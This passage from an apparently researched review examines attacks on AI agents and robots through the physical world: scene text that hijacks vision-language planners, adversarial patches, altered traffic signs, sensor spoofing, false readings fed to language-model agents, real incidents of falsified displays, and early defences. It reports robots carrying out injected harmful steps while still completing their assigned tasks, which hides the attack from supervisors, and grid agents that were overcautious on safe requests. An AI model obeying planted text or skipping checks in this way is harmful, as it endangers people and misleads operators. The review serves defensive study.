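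A second test gave the robots ordinary household tasks and used text in the scene to make them stop. GPT-4o's rate of successful plans fell from 53% to 13%, and Qwen3-VL's from 60% to 14%. The three models that had best resisted the harmful orders planned only 12% to 23% of the ordinary tasks correctly even without an attack, so their apparent safety may come partly from poor planning in general.

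The attacks described so far each targeted one robot. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested attacks on a group of simulated kitchen robots that GPT-4o mini controlled together. The software had no text recognition, so the researchers added the sign's words directly to the robot's description of its surroundings. They call their success rates an upper bound because real text recognition makes mistakes. They ran each attack condition only five times, so the percentages are rough.

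The researchers measured success by the share of harmful steps that a robot carried out. A robot told to break two objects would score 50% for breaking one. With one robot, a bare order placed in its surroundings scored 20%, while the same order in a plausible notice about the objects scored 70%. When the harmful goal required four steps in the right order, the average score for the three methods tested on both goals fell from 63% to 15%. The model apparently had trouble following long plans from a sign.

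In another condition, the robots encountered a false notice that the appliance they needed was faulty, with an instruction to put the food somewhere else. They completed only 20% of the attacker's steps, but they delivered no food in five runs, compared with an average of 77% of the items without an attack. In a plant, a robot that stops inspecting because of a false fault notice could be a serious problem even if it never follows the notice's instructions.

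With two robots, text that only the first robot saw made the second take part in the harmful task in all five runs, but text that only the second robot saw never affected the first. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this difference to the order in which the model produces the robots' actions. A single call to the model contains both robots' observations and produces both robots' actions, always starting with the first robot's, so the model had already chosen that action by the time text seen only by the second robot could influence it.

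The spread was weaker with three robots. Text seen by the first robot affected each of the others in 60% of runs, while text seen by the last robot affected neither of the others. If a company runs several inspection robots through one shared model, a label in one building might similarly affect a robot in another. In 13 of 30 attack runs with two or three robots, the team finished both its assigned task and the harmful one, so a supervisor who checked only whether the assigned task was done would have missed the attack.

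### Why the rates differ so much

Five of these studies tested GPT-4o, so their designs can be compared with the model held roughly constant. Attack success rates against GPT-4o range from 0% to 95%.

| Study | What GPT-4o saw | How the text was chosen | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Camera images from a vehicle | Selected from many candidates | A chosen word appeared in the output | 95% |
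| Burbano and colleagues | Photographs from a robotic car | Found by software search | The model gave the attacker's command | 88% and 93% |
| Li, Kang and colleagues | Simulator images with text laid over them | Refined by software | Another model judged the reply harmful | 59% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of a workspace | 20 fixed notes, averaged | The model chose the attacker's object and basket | 27% |
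| Li, Wang and colleagues | Photographs from smart glasses | Selected from many candidates | The model gave the false answer without crediting it to the sign | 26% at 1 metre, 0% at 2.5 metres |

How researchers chose the text explains a large part of the gap. Samarakoon's 27.0% is an average over 20 notes, many of which never worked, while the most successful note averaged 80% across the three models. An attacker would use the best note available, so the average understates the danger from a prepared attacker, though it may be a better guide to what an unprepared person could do. Tailoring a sign too closely to one picture can also make it less effective on others. When Burbano and colleagues made a separate sign for each landing picture, the success rate against GPT-4o rose to 84% on those pictures but fell to 48% on new ones, compared with 71% for signs designed to work on many pictures.

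Results also depend on how success is defined. Ling and colleagues counted a single word as a success, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues did not count an answer that openly credited the sign. Both measures would miss some attacks. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text that makes a robot's model reason for longer, which delays the robot without giving it a wrong command.

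Still images and moving robots can give different results even if the model behaves in the same way. A robot that approaches a sign sees it many times, and the text gets larger. Suppose the sign has a 20% chance of changing the command in each picture, and the robot takes ten pictures on its way past. If the pictures were independent, the chance of at least one wrong command would be

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

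Photographs of the same sign are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. A robot may also recover from one wrong command, for instance by stopping at the next photograph, but a drone can't recover once it has landed on the wrong roof. The rate per photograph therefore can't be treated as a rate per journey.

Vulnerability also depends on the model, but a model's family doesn't reliably predict it. Qwen3-VL-32B was by far the most resistant model in Samarakoon's test, yet larger or differently configured models from the same family were the most vulnerable in both the smart-glasses study and the household benchmark. Li, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were generally easier to mislead. Burbano and colleagues suggest this may be because a model with better text recognition can understand a sign even when the sign is not ideal for the scene.

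The studies' results also seem to conflict on labels that give no order. Such labels never worked in the sorting task, yet a false name misled GPT-4o in 91% of the aerial tracking tests. The likely explanation is that the sorting command already specified where to put the fruit, so the model didn't need the label, whereas in the tracking task it was looking for a name. An inspection robot is in a similar position to the tracking model, because it reads a nameplate to get information it doesn't have.

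### Newer models and product labels

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest targets were Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the smart-glasses study, and many of the highest rates come from models that are at least two years old, so those percentages should not be applied to current systems. Choi and colleagues found that newer models resist planted instructions in typed text much better, and some of this resistance may carry over to pictures. But newer models also read small or blurred text better, which gives a sign more chances to work. It is hard to predict which effect is larger without testing current models.

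The studies also used signs, notes and stickers made for the experiment, and none used a product label, a shipping label or a barcode. The nearest equivalent is Iranmanesh and Liu's sticker with the name of an object. A real product label contains many true details, such as a maker, a model number and a rating, and an attacker might change only one of them. The true details could make the false one more convincing, or the agent could check them against the equipment register.

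Ordinary software usually decodes a barcode into characters and looks them up or passes them on, so the vision-language model may never interpret the image. A false barcode would then act more like a false log entry. It could point the agent to the wrong pump's records, and it could also carry an instruction if the software passed on free text without checking its format.

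## Tests with altered objects and false sensor signals

The signs in the last group of experiments worked because the models could read them. Attackers can also mislead an agent without words, by changing how an object looks or what a sensor reports. The agent then reasons from false information about its surroundings, even though the attacker gives it no instructions.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it, although a person would still read it correctly. If f is an image classifier and x is a picture, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

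f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while no pixel changes by more than ε

If ε is small enough, a person cannot see the difference. The difference still affects the classifier, which combines thousands of pixels into one answer, so many tiny changes that push in the same direction add up.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker cannot adjust every pixel a camera records. Many physical attacks therefore use a patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the view but can have any design. People can see a patch, though they may mistake it for an ordinary sticker.

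In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that a standard classifier still misread many of them. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign, including in most video frames taken from a moving car.

In 2017, Lu and colleagues doubted that altered signs would fool a moving camera, because it sees a sign from many distances and angles, while an altered picture tends to fool a model from only a few of them. In their tests, the models classified most of the photographs correctly. Athalye and colleagues responded by designing alterations for many views at once, and made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier classified as a rifle from almost every side. The turtle showed that such objects can exist, but the researchers had chosen the classifier and knew how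 it worked. Someone who wants to fool a car usually knows neither which model it uses nor what the car's software does with the model's output.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

Many new cars have a camera that recognises traffic signs and shows them to the driver. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers altered speed limit signs without access to the car's software and consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. Two later studies, from 2022 and 2024, also reported success on one car model each. Results from a single model may not be typical of other cars.

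In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent cars from popular brands in the United States. They chose the three published attacks that seemed most likely to work, all of which use stickers to hide a sign from the car. They designed the stickers using two publicly available models, then drove each car past the signs on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car, and the team tried each one three times.

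| Attack | Success on other research models, as first published | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Second attack (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Third attack (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The original results did not predict which attack would do best. The 2022 attack had the highest published success rate and had already fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. The two combinations that worked both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate of 6.7% therefore reflects a serious weakness in one car rather than a small risk for every driver. An attacker who owned the same model could have found that weakness by trying a few stickers.

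The team reported its results to all four manufacturers and agreed not to reveal which car produced which result. It says only that the four cars it tested were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Owners of these models therefore can't tell whether theirs was the vulnerable one or whether its maker has fixed the problem.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four of those brands.

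### The car's memory

The low success rate may be partly due to cars keeping detected signs in memory. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must prevent detection during the entire approach, because the car stores the sign after a single correct detection.

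Suppose the approach to a sign contains m moments at which the car could memorise what it sees, and the attack works at each of them with probability x. If the moments are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding a real sign: x^m

inventing a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and inventing one succeeds 97% of the time. Averaging over single pictures would have given 50% for both.

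The team applied fuller versions of these formulas to printed signs it photographed outdoors, using the models the attacks were designed to fool. The 2018 attack's success rate fell from 56.8% per picture to 6.6% per approach, and the 2022 attack's fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. The 2019 attack's rate fell less, from 87.1% to 45.1%.

Memory is probably not the whole explanation. The fourth car lost the stop sign from memory within 20 seconds and still resisted every attack, while the only car the attacks fooled did retain the sign. The stickers may not have suited the models in most of the cars. The cars also drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with about 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. This gave them far more chances to detect the sign than they would have in traffic.

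The drives tested only hidden signs. False signs should be much easier, according to the team's formulas. For the 2019 attack, the calculated success rate on unfamiliar models was 64.2% for a false stop sign and 12.4% for a hidden one. The same would apply to an inspection robot that keeps a record of what it has read, because covering a pump's nameplate would achieve little once the robot had recorded it correctly.

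### Robots that turn pictures into movement

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a command in words directly into a robot's movements. It doesn't write a plan that a person or program could read before the robot moves, so a misread image directly affects the robot's movements.

*When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes how the attacks developed. The first ones needed full access to the model because attackers used its internal calculations to find a patch that made a robot arm move off course. A later method needed access only to the part of the model that encodes images.

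Two studies include tests on real robots. In the first, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues assumed that the attacker could watch only the start of the robot's movement before finalizing the patch's design. The patch made robots fail their tasks much more often in simulation and in the real world.

The second is *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026). It tested a robot arm running OpenVLA, a model anyone can download. The arm successfully put a yellow toy duck into a blue bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, but in only 5 of 20 with one. A defence that detected the patch raised this to 16 of 20.

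Both studies counted failed tasks, and making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches meant to steer a robot towards a movement the attacker chooses whenever a patch is in view. The attacker either has the model itself or can send it pictures and see which movements it returns.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, altered the appearance of a three-dimensional object near agents that follow directions in everyday language, such as "go through the door and turn left". After seeing the object, the agents stopped early or followed a route the attacker had chosen. The altered object also worked with directions and routes the team had not used to design it, but the team needed full access to the model.

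In their survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain how errors can grow in such robots. A misread image changes the robot's movement and therefore what its camera records next, which may cause another mistake. They also find that researchers have tested these attacks much less thoroughly in the real world than on computers. In the real world, a patch has to work despite changes in light, distance and angle, as well as the camera's automatic exposure.

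None of these robots was reading a gauge. A robot that inspects gauges would be a different kind of target, because it mostly has to read one number correctly and could take a second photograph from another angle before reporting it.

### Why a patch is less portable than a sentence

A patch exploits the specific parameters a model learned in training, so a patch designed for one model may not affect another. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) tested this by using earlier attacks to design patches with OpenVLA and pictures of real robots, then trying them on 12 models in a simulator. On average, the robots failed in only 18% to 21% of cases. A plain picture of a robot arm, not tuned to any model, caused failures in 23.45% of cases.

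That comparison changed two things at once, because the simulated scenes also looked different from the real ones. Newer attacks may transfer better. VLA-Hijack's own method did much better in the same tests. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a single patch designed to work across models, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that its patches transferred between five robot control models. But each of these papers reports on its own attack, and the tests on cars showed how much a published transfer rate can shrink when someone else tests the attack on a product.

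Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that changes to a robot's surroundings can stay effective across different models and even after software updates, because the attacker is changing the world and not the software. This is more convincing for changes such as moving a box into a robot's path, which will affect almost any robot, than for a patch, which works only on models that respond to its pattern.

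A written sign has an advantage here because its words mean roughly the same to every model that can read them, and an attacker can write a plausible sentence without knowing the model's internal numbers. The sign may still fail on a model that reads the words but ignores them, and the demonstrations with the simulated pump needed different texts for some models.

The two kinds of attack also call for different defences. Liu, Guo and colleagues separate them by what goes wrong first. In one, the camera reads a real notice correctly, but the robot obeys it, giving it authority it should not have. In the other, a patch or a false signal corrupts the image, so the failure is in perception itself. A filter that looks for hostile text would find nothing in a patch.

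### False signals to sensors

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor instead of altering the object. According to *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (2025), earlier research has shown that most sensors in autonomous systems, including satellite receivers, lidar, radar and motion sensors, are vulnerable to such attacks.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. According to *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), a stronger imitation can therefore overpower them and make a receiver calculate a false position. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), false positions caused a drone with a learned navigation system to reverse course and hit an obstacle. The attacker in that experiment could set the system's inputs to any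 value, which a real attacker might not be able to do. The system contained no language model.

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light from another source can look like a reflection, so the sensor may register an object that isn't there. In 2019, Cao and colleagues showed that false reflections could make Baidu's Apollo self-driving software detect a nonexistent obstacle just ahead.

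Many motion sensors contain tiny moving parts that sound can shake. In 2017, Trippel and colleagues used sound to make a Fitbit count steps that nobody had taken. *See No Evil* (2025) studies attacks in which sound disturbs a camera's motion sensors, which in turn blurs its pictures and makes software lose track of a person or vehicle. The paper assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the tracking model.

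Poor transfer between models offers little protection against false measurements. A receiver that reports the wrong position sends the same wrong numbers to any software that relies on it, whether a simple controller or the latest language model. The attack depends mainly on the sensor's hardware and on how close the attacker can get to it. The model can add some protection by comparing the measurements with other evidence, but it may have none or fail to use it.

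### Language models that received false readings

Researchers have rarely tested whether language models make that comparison. Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 studies of attacks on robots and similar systems up to 15 August 2026. Half involved perception, but only four involved the robot's record of its own state and surroundings, such as its position. Only two were specifically about false sensor signals. Phantom Menace attacked the sensors of vision-language-action models, and the other study gave false lidar readings to a language model.

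Including later work and work outside robotics, there appear to be three experiments in which a language-model agent received false measurements and then had to choose an action. A looser definition would add Phantom Menace and perhaps *AegisAgent* (2025), which deals with language models that recognise what a person is doing from motion sensors. One of its three routes of attack alters the motion signals or the text that describes them, but the models only classify the activity. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) includes fabricated sensor readings in a threat analysis of robots that use language models, but does not test them. *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024) tests "bad data injection", but uses the term for text that an attacker inserts into reports.

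In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) ran the lidar experiment in simulation. Ordinary software sorted the distances into eight directions, described each direction as clear or close, and put the description into the model's standing instructions. Dorzhiev tried three false patterns, such as an obstacle straight ahead or on every side. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, turned or stopped as the attacker wanted in 90 of 90 runs. Each pattern had 30 runs with a setting that removes most randomness, so the 90 runs amount to little more than three separate results.

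The model's response was unsurprising, because a robot should stop when its sensor reports obstacles all around it, and the model apparently had no camera image or earlier scan to compare with the description. The attacker also needed access to the robot's internal messages. As Dorzhiev points out, somebody with that access could usually send commands straight to the motors, and authenticating the messages would prevent both attacks. False readings are harder to trace than direct commands, though, because the logs show a robot reacting sensibly to obstacles.

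The format of the readings may also have mattered. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) found that language models often failed to use sensor data they received as numbers and believed the user instead, even though the sensors were correct in every test. The problem was specific to the numerical format, and Dorzhiev's model received words. A maintenance agent that reads raw numbers might therefore ignore a correct vibration value and believe a technician's mistaken note.

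The second experiment, *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026), simulates a team of robots that measure an area square by square. A language model runs each robot. One robot may be compromised and record false values, and the honest robots' instructions include a warning about this. When two robots measure the same square, the team averages their values if they are similar and discards both otherwise. A false value goes into the final map if no other robot measures that square.

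When two values disagree, the team can't tell which is false, so it loses the true one too. Each check also uses a measurement that could have covered a new square, which is a reason not to check everything. A robot that only occasionally reports false values therefore has a fair chance of going undetected.

The agents in the third experiment had much better evidence. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local power grid with 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the grid's voltage, and an agent had to decide whether a group of installations could export more power without pushing the voltage over the legal limit. The attacker falsified the installations' own data in a way that a residual test would barely detect. The agents could also read electricity meters that the attacker could not alter, and their tools showed where each piece of data came from.

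A simple script that trusted the grid's official estimate approved all 29 unsafe requests under each of two versions of the attack. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) faced the same requests and caused no violations in 174 decisions, which puts the true violation rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. Without being told to, they checked the meters in 89% to 100% of runs, saw that the voltage was higher than the estimate, and reduced the request, rejected it or referred it to a person.

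The meters probably explain much of the contrast with Dorzhiev's 90 out of 90. The models also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show how much of the contrast came from better evidence and how much from a better model. Testing the Claude agents without the meters would be a simple way to find out.

Xia then combined the false data with a planted note that appeared to come from the company managing the solar installations and said that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of the 29 unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the installations that had made the request and none where the simulation predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Three failures in 87 decisions are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest a use for injected text that the earlier experiments did not test. The text can keep the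 agent from checking the right meters, leaving the false data to persuade it that the voltage is safe.

The agents were also cautious when there was no attack and the request was safe, releasing only 68% to 76% of the power that the installations had asked to export. Like the models that ignored a specialist's correct diagnoses, they avoided one kind of error partly by making more of another.

The agents also had trouble with an ordinary mistake in the grid's records. Electricity networks usually have three live wires, called phases, and in some cases the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one. Haiku then caused violations on 4 of 23 unsafe requests and Sonnet on 1, with no attacker involved. The meters helped less here because the agents relied on the same records to know which phase each meter was on.

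## Recorded incidents of false readings and displays

The false readings that researchers gave to language-model agents existed only in simulations. Outside the laboratory, attackers have falsified data in working plants, aircraft and ships. As far as the published accounts show, these false data went to people and conventional software, not to language models.

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, uses the term *Manipulation of View* (2020) for attacks that change the information reported to operators or controllers, so that the real process may be in a very different state from the one reported. Its *Denial of View* (2020) covers temporary blockages of that information, and *Loss of View* (2020) covers lasting ones that someone has to fix by hand. Operators who stop receiving data at least know that something is wrong, whereas those who receive false data may not. MITRE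 adds that false data can also reach business analysis systems and lead to bad management decisions. A maintenance agent that reads exported plant data is in much the same position.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is malicious software that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. Langner's analysis of the code, *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), found two separate attacks. In a common account that merges them, Stuxnet showed operators recorded normal readings while it drove the centrifuges too fast.

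The earlier attack aimed to put extra stress on the centrifuges' rotors by raising the gas pressure. It recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds and replayed them in a loop until the attack ended. Operators' screens would have shown a plant running normally, and any alarm software would have received the same false values. The plant's own control program also received them and kept running, but it no longer controlled anything.

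The later attack, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed, at one stage raising it by about a third for 15 minutes. It suspended the controller's normal program rather than replaying recordings. The program then stopped updating the stored speeds, so any screen that showed them would have kept showing the old values. These would have looked right, because rotor speed barely changes in normal operation. Langner is not sure that the plant displayed rotor speeds at all.

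The evidence for the replay is strong because the replay is written into Stuxnet's code. Symantec, a security company, also found in its separate analysis, *Stuxnet 0.5*, that the software replayed normal values to keep operators unaware. The Langner Group wrote that Symantec's results basically matched its own, except on what certain valves did. However, the code shows only what the attackers designed. Langner notes that no information is available on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and calls the actual outcome unclear.

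The evidence that Stuxnet damaged centrifuges is indirect. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses reports from international inspectors to show that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at the plant in late 2009 or early 2010. Up to 10% of centrifuges of this type failed each year, or about 870 at the plant's peak of 8,692, so Iran apparently lost more in a few months than it would normally lose in a bad year.

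Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out others, such as a batch of poorly made machines. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said the country had caught the virus before it did any harm.

The timing fits the rotor-speed attack better than the pressure attack, because Langner dates the change of method to 2009. The replayed readings are the most famous part of Stuxnet, but no known damage can be firmly linked to them.

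A replay would also pass the residual test, because the readings came from the real plant and therefore agree with each other. But real sensor noise never repeats exactly, so software that examined the fast signal might notice the loop. A maintenance agent like Condition Insight would probably miss it, since it receives only one summary value per interval.

The rotor-speed attack had a different weakness. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound did not pass through the infected controller, so an agent that read only the controller's values would have missed it.

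### Water, energy and government systems in 2026

FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with five other US agencies, describes a campaign that has disrupted PLCs in water and wastewater systems, energy, and government services, including local municipalities, since at least March 2026.

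The attackers falsified data on HMI and SCADA displays and tampered with project files, which contain a PLC's program and settings. In a few cases, the campaign disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

The first version of the advisory, from 7 April, reported that the attackers had copied project files and manipulated displays. The 22 July update reported that they had also changed or deleted parts of the programs and disabled critical alarms and shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to operators. At one victim, they left the part of the program that ran the process but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

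Disabling an alarm falsifies data by omission. A missing alarm, unlike a false number, leaves no entry for a person or an agent to check.

The tampering is well established because the agencies investigated it with the victims. They attribute it to an Iranian-affiliated group, but this is an intelligence assessment, and the advisory publishes only part of the evidence for it. The advisory does not name or count the victims, describe what the false displays showed, or say whether any operator acted on them. The losses may have come mainly from the altered programs, with the false displays only helping to hide the problem.

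The advisory also shows why such attacks are hard to count. It classifies the display tampering under MITRE's general category for data manipulation, not under manipulation of view. An April 2025 version of MITRE's entry for manipulation of view lists only two examples, Stuxnet and the power-grid malware Industroyer. Counting the examples in that entry would make false displays seem extremely rare.

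### Fuel gauges and a weather station

In May 2026, CNN's Sean Lyngaas reported that intruders had broken into the systems that measure fuel in storage tanks at gas stations in several US states. In some cases they changed the displayed readings but not the actual fuel levels. The intrusions caused no known damage, although The Jerusalem Post notes that such access could in principle stop a system from detecting a leak.

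This case is less certain than the PLC campaign because it relies on unnamed sources. They suspected Iran but warned that the intruders had left too little evidence to identify them definitively.

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* reported that somebody had manipulated a tank gauge at an oil and gas company and set off false alarms. It also described tampering with "water pressure values" at a water facility and an incident at a grain silo.

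A later bulletin from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Non-state activity targeting Canadian operational technology*, uses information up to January 2026 and describes what are probably the same three incidents. According to the bulletin, the fuel gauging system was at an airport, and the intruder could view it but not manipulate its controls. The bulletin also reports that the intruder at the water facility manipulated the valve controls, so the pressure really did change. The two incidents that looked like false readings in the October alert may therefore not have involved any, but the bulletin does not mention a correction.

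In a French case from April 2026, the suspected motive was betting profit. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that the national weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint about tampering with the system that measures Paris's daily temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport. Twice that month, users of the betting platform Polymarket had won money on unexpected temperature spikes. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) adds that technicians examined the data and inspected the station before the complaint, and that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual amount.

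These reports describe only a suspicion and the start of an investigation. If the suspicion is right, somebody falsified a public measurement because money depended on it. The bets depended on the temperature recorded at the airport, whatever the real temperature was. A company would create a similar incentive if it let an agent pay contractors or approve repairs based on a single sensor reading.

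### Aircraft

Satellite navigation provides the best statistics on interference with measurements, although most of them do not isolate false data. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), published by the airlines' trade association IATA, covers both jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and crews usually notice it at once. Spoofing, which sends false signals, sometimes triggers no warning in the cockpit, and IATA considers it the greater safety risk. Interference can also cause false "pull up" warnings from the system that alerts pilots to nearby ground, or keep that system silent when it should warn them.

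Aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021 and 57.1 times per 1,000 in 2025, though the 2025 figure is provisional. The data come from the aircraft rather than from voluntary reports, so they do not depend on a pilot noticing a problem. But a spoofed receiver still produces a position, so a count of lost signals can miss spoofing. IATA is still developing a separate measure of spoofing.

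Incident reports distinguish jamming from spoofing. According to IATA figures in Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026), reports of jamming rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, while reports of spoofing rose by 193%. The rate of signal loss rose by about 43% over the same period. Spoofing reports may have grown faster because spoofing is spreading, because crews have become better at recognising and reporting it, or both.

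India's aviation ministry told Parliament that airlines had reported 1,951 cases of satellite navigation interference between November 2023 and November 2025, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. The count began when the regulator made such reports compulsory, so it can't be used to tell whether interference was less common before then. It also includes all kinds of interference, not just false positions.

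### Ships

On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea. An analysis by the tracking company Pole Star Global, published on the shipping news site gCaptain, found that some of the positions the ship broadcast were too far south and that satellite interference was the likely cause. The day before the grounding, a UK maritime security office had received several reports of interference in the Red Sea that lasted for hours.

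The grounding is certain, and interference is a plausible cause. However, the broadcast positions do not show what the crew saw on their own screens or whether they relied on it. An expert quoted by India Seatrade News called the incident "jamming". If that term is accurate, the crew may have had no position reading, which would make this a case of denial of view.

The wider evidence for ships comes from a survey, which also cannot establish what each crew believed during an incident. The Royal Institute of Navigation asked 300 captains and more than 100 experts about interference, and GPS World's *RIN report* mentions at least two collisions and groundings in 2025.

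Accidents without an attacker provide better evidence of how people react to a wrong display, because official investigators can interview the crew and examine the equipment. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes how, in May 2022, one of three GPS units on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar began to give false positions, probably because of a faulty antenna. These positions appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the ship's tracking system. The crew and a local pilot did not realise they were wrong, and the ship came within 200 metres of a reef.

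Three units would have been enough to outvote a single faulty one. But the displays apparently all used the faulty unit, so their agreement was not extra evidence that the position was correct. An agent that read the position from several of these displays could have made the same mistake.

People can also overlook a conflict between a screen and the view from the window. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026) describes how a bulk carrier ran aground between Sweden and Denmark on 31 May 2025, in good visibility. The electronic chart lacked detail because the crew had not installed the right charts, not because anyone had falsified it. The officers passed several navigation marks without noticing that the chart did not show them. An alarm then warned of shallow water, and somebody on the bridge acknowledged it without taking action. The master realised what was wrong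 and turned the ship too late to prevent the grounding.

### What an AI agent might have done

None of these incidents is known to have misled an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from researchers' tests on commercial products, such as Choi and colleagues' use of forged records, but those products were not running machinery. It is still unknown whether anyone has misled a working agent through a physical data channel.

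Even a complete lack of public cases would say little about how vulnerable agents are. The expected number of published cases in a year is roughly

agents in use × share attacked × success rate × share recognised as attacks × share made public

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 plants use agents and attackers target 1% of them each year. Half the attacks succeed, victims recognise one in ten of the successful attacks, and they publish one in ten of the attacks they recognise. The expected number of published cases is then 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If only 5% of attacks succeeded, it would be 0.005 a year. A year without a published case would be likely at either success rate, so it could not show which rate was right.

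Victims may well recognise only a very small share of attacks, because an agent that acts on a false reading leaves logs that look sensible, as Dorzhiev's robot did. If a person approved the agent's decision, the investigation might blame that person or the sensor. To confirm an attack on the agent, investigators would need a copy of everything it had read, which many companies may not keep. They would also need evidence of the pump's real condition and, ideally, a second run of the agent with the true data.

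It is also unclear whether an agent would have done better than the people in these incidents. An agent that saw only Stuxnet's replayed readings would have had no more reason for suspicion than the operators did. If it also had the maintenance records, it might have noticed that centrifuges kept breaking while the pressure readings looked normal. But it might also have blamed the breakages on poor manufacturing, a reasonable explanation given the machine's history.

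Xia's agents are a more encouraging comparison, but they could check meters that the attacker could not alter. Published accounts rarely record which independent measurements the victims had, so researchers cannot easily rerun an incident with an agent in the operator's place. The Rosco Poplar would be a good case to try because the ship had two other GPS units. A simulation could show an agent the false displays, with and without those units' readings, and measure how often the agent recognised the error before the ship reached the reef.

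## Trials of defences that filter or mark incoming data

Developers designed most defences against prompt injection for agents that read web pages and email. Some defences label or remove untrusted text before the model reads it. Others train the model to distrust such text, or check the model's plan after it has read the text. Researchers have tried several defences on computer logs and photographs of signs, but apparently not on records from a working plant. These defences mainly target injected instructions, so they would not have corrected the false position on the Rosco Poplar's displays.

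### Warnings in the system prompt

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The easiest defence is to add a warning there that the agent may come across instructions from other people and should ignore them.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested such a warning on the models that planned for the fruit-sorting robot arm. They also tested a second call to the same model to check the plan, and software that covered all text in the photograph. They tested each defence against the same 20 hostile notes, in 1,800 trials per model. The table shows the attack success rates.

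| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text in the photograph covered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

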